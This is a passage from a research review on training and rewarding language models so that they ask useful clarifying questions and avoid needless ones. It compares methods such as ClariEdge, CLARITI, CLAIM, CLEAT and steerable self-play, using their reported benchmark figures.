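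They also set the form of the question according to the number of possible meanings. If there are two or three, the target response lists each with a short answer and then asks which one the person meant. With four to eight, it gives only the list, and with more, it asks an open question. When someone asks whether "the language that descended from Common Brittonic" is still spoken, the response answers for Welsh, Breton and Cornish before asking which was meant. Even if the question is unnecessary, the person has probably got an answer, much as Bing's users still got their search results.

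The team fine-tuned Granite 4.1, an IBM model with 3 billion parameters, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a comparatively small set of additional numbers. The other models in the table received the rules in a prompt, without worked examples. The test had 104 ambiguous queries, 200 easy negatives and 79 hard ones.

| Model | Ambiguous queries caught | Needless questions, easy negatives | Needless questions, hard negatives | Overall accuracy |
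|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 3B, prompted | 26.9% | 12.0% | 44.3% | 64.8% |
| Granite 4.1 3B, fine-tuned | 91.3% | 0.5% | 3.8% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 48.1% | 9.5% | 7.6% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 93.3% | 27.5% | 51.9% | 73.1% |

Labeling every query clear, and so never asking a question, would have scored 73%. The prompted Granite scored lower than that, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same. Fine-tuning made Granite much better at catching ambiguous queries and cut its needless questions from about 21% of all clear queries to 1.4%.

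To find out how much the hard negatives contributed, the team trained an older small model, Granite 4.0 Micro, with and without them:

| Training data | Ambiguous queries caught | Needless questions, easy negatives | Needless questions, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 84.6% | 1.5% | 12.7% |
| Everything except hard negatives | 97.1% | 2.5% | 64.6% |

Without the hard negatives, the model still handled ordinary clear questions well but asked for clarification on most of the clear questions that only looked ambiguous. It had apparently learned to react to expressions like "this division" without checking the conversation. It also became better at catching ambiguous queries, which is unlikely to be a result of its training set being about a fifth smaller.

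The choice of test matters just as much. On a test with only ambiguous queries and easy negatives, the model trained without hard negatives would have scored about 97% and the one trained with them about 94%, so the researchers would have chosen the model that asks more needless questions.

Part of the fine-tuned model's success probably comes from learning how this dataset was made. The fine-tuned Granite 4.1 made no mistakes on the 196 test queries that came with documents, but none of those queries was a hard negative. Annotators wrote the ambiguous ones specifically for the dataset, using expressions such as "the park" without naming a park, and a program then attached them to existing conversations. About a quarter were attached to conversations about something else. The clear queries were natural continuations of their conversations, so a model could separate the two groups partly by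 style. Accuracy was 93.0% on the queries without documents, which did include hard negatives.

The skill transferred to new subjects. Granite 4.0 Micro scored 92.4% on conversations about the subjects it had trained on, compared with 92.6% on banking and 90.2% on telecommunications, which were both new to it. But the team created most of the test queries for the new subjects by the same process as the training data.

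ClariEdge also covers only one kind of gap, where an expression could refer to several things. The gift request would therefore probably count as clear, as it does under Lee and colleagues' criterion.

### What the category labels add

A team could use category labels to balance its training data, so that it doesn't include a thousand examples with missing dates and only ten with missing places. The model could also learn to write the label first, as a step towards deciding what to ask.

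Testing the second idea would require training two copies of a model on the same requests and questions, with only one writing labels. A third copy, trained with shuffled labels, would show whether the categories themselves help or whether any extra step would work as well. None of the training studies described here reports such a comparison, so they don't show that the categories caused their gains. *Clarifying Ambiguities* compared results with and without types, but only in prompts.

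The training examples in *CLAIM* name the missing "dimension" before giving the clarifying question, although a language model made up each name freely instead of choosing from a list. To see which parts of their method mattered, the researchers trained several versions, changing how they decided which requests needed a question and how they chose among possible questions. They do not describe a version without the dimension names.

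Their results do suggest that a model can learn what to ask about without CLAMBER's labels. They had another model judge whether each question addressed the right dimension of the query. On CLAMBER, 33% of the untrained Llama's questions did, compared with 56% for the version trained on IN3. That version was no better at deciding when to ask, so learning what to ask about seems to transfer more easily. IN3's detailed descriptions may have taught the model to look for specific gaps, regardless of how they are labeled.

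Toles, Huang and Yu (2025) went further in *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples* by using neither labels nor example questions. They took trivia questions that require two or more facts and deleted one of those facts from the material given to the model. For example, one question is whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, but the material gives only Conan Doyle's dates. The model has to ask for the missing fact. A second model replies with one fact, chosen from the original facts and about forty irrelevant ones, and a third tries to answer the trivia question.

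To create training data, the researchers had Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, write a question for each example. They knew which fact they had deleted from the example, so they could keep the question only if the reply was that fact. Otherwise, the model tried again, up to 40 times, with slightly more randomness on each attempt. They then fine-tuned the same model on the questions they had kept and called the result Alexpaca. Nobody wrote example questions or labelled gaps for the training data.

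They measured success by how much of the lost accuracy a question restored:

recovery = 100 × (score with the reply − score without it) / (score with the deleted fact − score without it)

| Source of the questions | Recovery, full set (7,404 examples) | Recovery, smaller set (400 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the trivia question | 22.5 | 29.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.9 | 11.8 |
| Alexpaca | 37.2 | 39.1 |
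| GPT-4o | 41.7 | 46.2 |
| A person | Not tested | 84.4 |

In their abstract, Toles and colleagues report a 27.6% improvement in recovery, but the detailed results don't give exactly that figure. Recovery rose by 10.3 points on the full set, a relative increase of 38%, and by 27.3 points on the smaller set. Despite these gains, repeating the trivia question was a surprisingly strong alternative. It often worked because the replying model tended to choose facts that shared words with the question.

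Alexpaca has no reported rate of needless questions. Every example lacked a fact, and Toles and colleagues explicitly set aside the problem of deciding whether anything was missing. Training only on such examples does not teach a model when not to ask a question.

The filter also rewarded questions for drawing out the deleted fact, which did not always improve the final answer. In the smaller set, Alexpaca's questions drew out the deleted fact 189 times, compared with 145 for GPT-4o's, but improved the final answer in only 72 cases, compared with 80 for GPT-4o's. Sometimes another fact would have helped just as much, or the deleted one made no difference. Filtering questions by whether the final answer improved produced no statistically significant gain, possibly because the answering model's own errors obscured the effect of a good question.

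## Training by rewarding questions that help

A fine-tuned model learns to copy questions that somebody judged to be good. Alternatively, the model can write its own questions and receive a reward for those whose answers improve the result, which requires no reference questions. For the gift request, a question about the budget and one about the mother's hobbies could both earn a reward if each led to better suggestions.

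### What a question is worth

The value of a question is the expected success after the answer, minus the expected success without it, minus the cost of asking:

value = E(success with the answer) − E(success without it) − cost

Suppose someone tells an assistant, "Send my mother flowers for her birthday." The request leaves out the date (a temporal gap) and the flowers she likes (a personal gap). The order succeeds if the flowers arrive on the right day and she likes them. Say the assistant has a 20% chance of guessing the date and a 90% chance of choosing flowers she likes, or 94% if it knows her favourites. The person minds each question as much as a drop of 5 percentage points in the chance of success.

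| Question | Success without the answer | Success with the answer | Value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is her birthday? | 18% | 90% | +67 |
| Which flowers does she like? | 18% | 18.8% | −4.2 |
| Which flowers does she like? (date already known) | 90% | 94% | −1 |

Only the question about the date is worth asking, and that result depends on the numbers rather than the categories. If most of the florist's bouquets contained lilies and the mother was allergic to them, the assistant would be far less likely to choose well without asking, and the personal question would be worth asking too. LHAW's priority score resembles the first part of this calculation, but it relies on a model's advance estimates and includes no penalty for asking.

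*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* defines a question's benefit as the best result the assistant could expect with the answer minus the best it could expect without it. In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead compare the results a particular assistant actually gets with and without the answer. By that measure, an assistant gains nothing from an answer it ignores or misreads, even if a better assistant could have used it.

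The value of a question also differs from the amount of information its answer provides. If an assistant has to choose between two flights on the same airline, asking when the person needs to arrive can affect the choice, but asking which airline they prefer can't, even though the answer may reveal something about them. Huang and colleagues give a mathematical version, in which a model has to predict a coin toss. Learning the result of an unrelated draw from a hundred numbers provides about 6.6 bits of information but leaves the chance of success at 50%. Learning how the coin landed provides only one bit but raises the chance of success to 100%.

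Measuring a question's value directly takes a lot of computation, because the assistant has to finish the task both with and without the answer, usually several times. Much of the research therefore studies substitutes that take less.

### Which gaps matter in software reports

*Asking What Matters*, by Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), builds its six categories of missing information into the reward. The categories come from notes by experts who had rated software reports from 0 to 3 for underspecification. Two of the researchers coded the notes on reports rated 2 or higher. They coded the first 30 independently, compared their decisions, and then coded the rest in batches. They needed no new categories when they applied the finished scheme to 50 other reports. They describe their disagreements as minor but give no agreement coefficient.

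| Category | Example of a missing detail | Weight in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Error information | The error message | 0.340 |
| Implementation details | Which function to change | 0.184 |
| Version and environment | The version of Python | 0.163 |
| Reproduction steps | The command that triggers the fault | 0.143 |
| Expected behaviour | The correct return value | 0.105 |
| External references | What an inaccessible link says | 0.065 |

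The weights estimate how much each category affects an agent's success. To obtain them, the researchers had GPT-5 mark which categories appeared in each of 500 reports and write three versions of each report with some categories removed. A coding agent then attempted 700 of these versions and fixed 23.7% of the faults, compared with 43.8% when it had the complete reports.

Some versions lacked two or three categories, so the researchers divided the loss among them using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Suppose an agent fixes 20% of faults with neither error information nor the software version, 40% with only error information, 24% with only the version, and 50% with both. Error information adds 20 points if it comes first and 26 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 23. The version adds 4 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes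 second, so its value is 7. The two values add up to the full 30-point gain.

The researchers trained three statistical models to predict success from which of the six categories were present, rather than testing every combination. They then calculated how much each category changed each prediction and averaged the sizes of these changes. This average ignores direction, so a category that made success less likely could score as high as one that helped. The score also depends on both a category's effect and how often the rewrites removed it, because a category that is nearly always present rarely changes a prediction much.

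The ranking is tentative because the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers treat the order as a trend. They report that the statistical models were right more than 80% of the time, compared with 52% for always predicting the more common outcome. But if the agent failed on 76% of the 700 versions, always predicting failure would have been right 76% of the time, and 80% would be a much smaller improvement than the 52% baseline suggests.

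Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that the details people most often omit aren't the ones that matter most, but their text and table disagree on the figures behind this claim. In the text, expected behaviour is missing from 65% of the reports and error information from 33%, while the table swaps the two figures. If the table is right, error information is both the most common omission and the most damaging, which would contradict their argument.

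### What the person can answer

A question about an important detail is useless if the person can't answer it. The researchers call a question answerable if the complete report contains the answer and the shortened version doesn't. They had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about 500 shortened reports, then compared the answerable ones with the rest. Answerable questions tended to be about things the person could see, copy or run. "Share the stack trace" (the program's record of where it failed) is answerable, but "What is the middleware execution order?" is about internal workings that few people reporting a fault would know. This is only a rough measure of what people know, since they may be able to answer questions their original report didn't cover.

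The reward is the average of four scores for the set of questions a model writes about one report:

reward = (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance) / 4

*Non-redundancy* is the share of questions that the shortened report doesn't already answer. *Diversity* is the share that don't repeat one another or recent questions about other reports. *Answerability* is the share that the complete report answers, and *relevance* is the average weight of the questions' categories. A set that scores below 0.5 on either of the first two measures gets nothing for the later ones.

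Suppose a model asks one question each about the error, the version and the steps to reproduce the fault. None is redundant, and two are answerable. With the weights in the table, relevance is about 0.22 and the reward is about 0.72. Replacing the version question with another about the error would raise the reward by only 0.015, while making the unanswerable question answerable would raise it by 0.083. The categories therefore affect this reward less than its four equal parts suggest.

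The reward includes no penalty per question, and it doesn't depend on whether the agent fixes the fault. Rewarding success directly would have required running the agent for up to 30 steps on every set of questions the model tried.

### What the reward achieved

The team built CLARITI by fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 3,000 examples and then training it with this reward on 1,000 more. In the final test, a coding agent attempted 250 shortened reports, and a simulated user used the complete versions to answer the questions.

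| Source of the questions | Faults fixed | Questions per report | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| CLARITI, fine-tuning only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38% |
| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| CLARITI without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
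| Complete report | 41.6% | – | – |

CLARITI recovered three-quarters of the success lost through missing information, and GPT-5 recovered a little over two-thirds, a difference of only three reports out of 250. CLARITI's clearer advantage is that it asked 41% fewer questions. It still asked three per report, and nearly two of those typically brought in no new information.

CLARITI's questions shifted toward the subjects the reward favored, though not consistently. About 26% of them asked for error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. But 12% asked for implementation details, which had the second-highest weight, compared with 16% of GPT-5's. On a report of stray spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots, a reproducible example and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting program's internal spacing. On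 another report, CLARITI asked nothing, while GPT-5 asked only questions that the complete report couldn't answer.

The version without the relevance reward comes closest to testing the categories. It fixed 12 fewer faults than the full version, which is encouraging, but it also asked fewer questions, and that may explain some of the difference. The team didn't try equal or shuffled weights, so the result doesn't show whether the Shapley estimates helped or whether any reward for asking about a recognised category would have worked as well.

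Removing the answerability reward did more damage. The researchers conclude that unanswerable questions clutter the agent's instructions and make its work worse. Their figures for GPT-5 nano don't fit this explanation well. GPT-5 nano asked twice as many questions, and an equally small share were answerable, yet the agent fixed noticeably more faults with its help.

### Judging a question after the reply

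In ordinary preference training, people compare responses before seeing how the conversation continues. A complete answer can look better than a question, even if the answer assumes the wrong meaning. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, proposed comparing responses only after the person has replied and the model has answered.

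They tested this on factual questions with several accepted answers. Each accepted answer has its own simulated user, which replies to the clarifying question and checks whether the model then gives that answer. If a query has two meanings, a direct answer can satisfy one user, while a good question can satisfy both, so training favours the question. If the question satisfies only one user, the direct answer wins the tie, which acts as a very small penalty for asking.

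Training on these preferences helped models choose better questions. When Llama 3 had to ask a question every time, its answers scored an F1 of 36.5 after this training. They scored 30.9 after training on preferences from an ordinary reward model, which rated the questions without seeing any replies, and 31.5 with neither kind of preference training.

The method was much less successful at teaching a model when to ask. A version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer agreed with human ambiguity labels 53.7% of the time, barely above the 52.1% expected from random choices with the same rate of asking. Agreement with these labels is a strict measure, because asking about an ambiguous query doesn't help a model that can't answer it under either reading. The model did better on a measure of whether it answered directly when its direct answer was right (61.9%, against 55.4% for random choices).

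Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, make the cost of asking explicit. They also consider a third option, an answer that covers several meanings. The reward is:

reward = accuracy − (price per question × questions) − (price per word × words in the answer)

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100. If a question would raise expected accuracy from 40 to 55, it is worth asking when the penalty for asking is 2 but not when it is 20. The assistant's prompt includes the penalties, so one model can learn to ask more when the penalty for questions is low and to list several answers when the penalty for words is low. Someone driving might set a high penalty for words, and someone in a hurry might set a high penalty for questions.

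One model plays the user and another plays the assistant. They hold many conversations about the same query under different penalties, with at most one question per conversation. The program finds the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across the query's possible meanings. The assistant then trains on the best conversations that follow that sequence. Averaging prevents a lucky guess about one meaning from looking like a good policy.

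| Model | Asked when a question was free | At a price of 2 | At a price of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 34% | 30% | 22% |

These rates are for questions from AmbigQA. The trained model asked fewer clarifying questions as the penalty for asking rose, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more. The trained model also adjusted smoothly to penalties it hadn't seen in training.

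### Disagreement between answers

A different approach looks for signs of a gap in the answers that models give. *CLAIM* has five models answer the same query and groups answers with similar meanings. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the uncertainty is the entropy:

E = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when all five models agree. With natural logarithms, it is 0.50 when one model disagrees with the other four and 0.67 when they split three to two. The researchers treat 0.45 or above as a sign that the query needs clarification, so one disagreement is enough. Another model judges whether the query lacks essential information, and a further judgement settles any conflict between the two results.

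For a query that needs clarification, a model writes three candidate questions, each about a different missing detail. A simulated user answers each question, and the five models answer the query again with that information. The best question is the one that most reduces the entropy of their answers. For example, if the models first split three to two on the gift request and all agree after the user answers a question about hobbies, that question reduces entropy by 0.67.

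This procedure is too slow to run for every request, so the team used it to produce about 10,000 training examples for a single model. They trained the model on these examples with fine-tuning, then with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning reward measured how closely the model's output matched the synthetic example, including the decision to ask and the format, but not whether the question led to a better answer.

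Choosing training questions by their effect on entropy raised the share of the fine-tuned model's questions that addressed the right detail on CLAMBER from 45% to 62%. The final model decided when to ask about as accurately as ClariLM, with roughly a twelfth as many training examples.

Agreement between models is still an imperfect substitute for a good result. Five models might all suggest the same scented candle for a mother who hates scented candles. They might also disagree simply because the gift request has many good answers, none of which would disappoint her.

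### Comparing a question with carrying on

CLEAT comes closest to measuring a question's value directly. It runs the assistant several times from the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden user goal. In some runs the assistant gets an answer to a particular question, and in others it continues without that answer. The question's estimated value is the difference in average success between the two sets of runs. The assistant may still ask something later in the runs without the answer, so the estimate excludes the value of information it would have obtained anyway.

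A small additional model, called the controller, learns to predict these differences. It receives a list of up to six things the assistant could ask about, predicts the value of each, and chooses the highest if it is above zero. In one case, someone had removed the modulus from a modular arithmetic problem. The system asked for it and solved the problem, while two other trained systems assumed a modulus and worked on the wrong problem.

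As the assistant trains alongside the controller, a question can become more valuable because the assistant gets better at using the answer, or less valuable because it gets better at managing without one. When the researchers stopped updating the controller during the assistant's training, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six tests.

Another experiment compared information with value by using a measure of information gain, instead of predicted value, to choose which questions the assistant explored in training. Success on airline-service tasks fell from 35.0% with predicted value to 23.3%, below the 26.7% achieved with no guidance. Results on the other five tests also fell, though some of the differences were small.

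With a 4-billion-parameter model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten main comparisons. On IN3, where most tasks are vague, it asked questions on 85.6% of the vague tasks and correctly judged whether to ask on 83.95% of all tasks. The best competing method was correct on 77.5%, but asking on every task would have been correct on 88%.

CLEAT's two figures are averages over three runs, and they imply that it asked a question in about 11 of the 39 clear cases, or 28%. This is better than its overall accuracy suggests, because a system that always asked would have done so in all 39. But there is no penalty for asking unless a benchmark sets one, so the controller may recommend a question for a very small expected gain.

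### Patient and impatient users

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* deals with the impatience of real users, using image generation as its task. A program starts with a detailed description of a photograph, hides between 1 and 15 of its details, and rewrites the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant asks questions and then writes a new description for the image generator. The assistant's reward is the share of hidden details that the new description recovers.

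The patient simulated user answers one question for each hidden detail. The impatient one may stop earlier, and the assistant doesn't know when. If the maximum number of questions is B, the chance that the user answers no more than b questions is:

P(patience ≤ b) = (b / B)^1.5

With a maximum of four questions, the user answers only one of them 12.5% of the time and all four 35% of the time. The researchers expected training with this user to teach an assistant to ask its most valuable questions first.

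| Assistant | No questions | Patient user | Impatient user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15% | 28% | 28% |
| Trained with the patient user | 14% | 78% | 69% |
| Trained with the impatient user | 18% | 76% | 66% |

The table gives the share of hidden details recovered. Training made almost no difference when the assistants couldn't ask anything, so they had learned to ask better questions rather than make better guesses. Training with the impatient user gave no advantage, even when the test users were impatient.

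Both trained assistants asked longer questions than the untrained one, by 22 to 37 words on average, and got longer answers. Part of the improvement may therefore come from fitting more into each turn. When the trained assistants could choose when to stop asking, they usually asked too few questions, and recovery fell by 7 to 13 points. They had not practiced this decision because their training fixed the number of questions in advance.

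The researchers then ran a preregistered study with 76 people, who completed 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a target image, wrote a request for it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. Each person used both the untrained assistant and the one trained with the patient user.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
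| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the conversation | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity to the target image | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People got closer to the target in less time, although they read and wrote more. The similarity score compares numerical representations of two images, and the study didn't show that people were more satisfied with the results. Participants could look at the target whenever they needed to answer a question, whereas someone who wants a picture for a birthday card may not have decided what colour the balloons should be.

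### Simulated users as a weak point

All these methods train with simulated users, which make asking look easier than it often is. A simulated user usually has a complete, fixed account of what the person wants, whereas a real person may not know the answer, misunderstand the question, or change their mind after seeing a draft.

The simulated user can also know too much. In the experiments by Zhang, Knox and Choi, it saw the correct answer before replying. Asking a question first raised Llama 2's F1 from 25.4 to 38.3 even on queries with only one accepted answer, where there should have been little to clarify. The researchers suggest that questions can help models recover correct answers in general. Another possibility is that the replies contained hints, which a real person asking who sang a song couldn't give. The team removed replies that stated the answer outright, but the remaining replies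 could still have narrowed the possibilities.

Another risk is that an assistant learns the habits of one simulated user. Huang and colleagues used the same model to play the user in training and in testing, so their results can't rule this out. Berant and colleagues got similar results after replacing their simulated user with a different model, which is reassuring, although both models came from the same family.

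The image study provides the only direct comparison between simulated users and people. The trained assistant's advantage in similarity was between 0.04 and 0.20 in simulation, depending on the measure and conditions, but only 0.01 to 0.03 with people. The two tests used different requests, which may explain part of the gap. People also answered fewer questions from the better assistant, whereas the quality of the questions didn't affect how long the simulated user kept answering. The researchers suggest that people may stop once they feel they have communicated enough.

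### Needless questions on complete requests

Rewarding useful questions doesn't automatically prevent needless ones. In this table, the figures for CLAIM, CLEAT, and the Llama 2 model from Zhang, Knox and Choi are estimates based on other published scores.

| Method | Test | Incomplete or ambiguous requests questioned | Complete or clear requests questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences after the reply (Llama 2) | AmbigQA | 58% | 53% |
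| Steerable self-play | AmbigQA | 40% | 26% |
| Steerable self-play | PACIFIC (financial documents) | 43% | 21% |
| CLAIM | ClariLM's test set | 83% | 20% |
| CLAIM | IN3 | 92% | 46% |
| CLAIM | CLAMBER | 74% | 44% |
| CLEAT | IN3 | 86% | 28% |

On IN3, CLAIM was more accurate overall than CLEAT (87% vs. 84%) but asked clarifying questions on a larger share of the clear tasks. On CLAMBER, CLAIM still asked them for nearly half of the clear queries, about as many as ClariLM did.

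The rates for steerable self-play are averages over all the penalties for asking a question. They include conversations with no penalty, where the reward gave the model no reason to avoid needless questions. On PACIFIC, the same model had asked about only 5% of the clear queries before training, but it had also failed to ask about most of the ambiguous ones. CLARITI and the image assistants don't appear in the table because their tests contained no complete requests.

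### Moving to a new domain

CLARITI would be the hardest of these systems to move to a new kind of task. Its test reports came from different software projects than its training data, but its categories and weights apply only to software faults. A team building a travel assistant would need new categories, a large set of trips with details removed, and a reliable way to tell whether each trip had succeeded. The team could start with CLAMBER's categories but would still have to measure how much each one mattered.

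CLAIM needs no such list, and its researchers tested it on three datasets that they hadn't used for training. The uneven rates of needless questions show that its decisions transferred only partly. CLEAT was tested on two interactive games that it hadn't trained on and beat the other methods on both, by 9 points of cumulative score on one and 3 percentage points on the other. The evidence for the remaining methods is narrower. Steerable self-play transferred to new prices, and the image assistant transferred from simulated users to people, but neither result shows that a policy would work on a different kind of task.

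### Seeing why an assistant asked

Categories make a reward easier to inspect. A developer can see that CLARITI's weights are higher for questions about errors, and change them if they seem wrong. The person answering the question doesn't automatically get this information, because a separate model assigns the categories during training.

CLAIM names the missing detail before writing its question, so an assistant could show that name to the person. The name describes what the question is about but not why the answer matters. CLEAT instead records the possible subjects of a question and the predicted value of each. A developer could see that it ranked arrival time above airline, but the controller's prediction is only a number and doesn't explain how the arrival time would change the booking.

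With steerable self-play, the penalties are visible and a person could adjust them, which may be more useful than an explanation to someone tired of being asked questions. But the penalties can explain only why an assistant asks more or less often in general, not why it asked for a birthday rather than a favourite flower.
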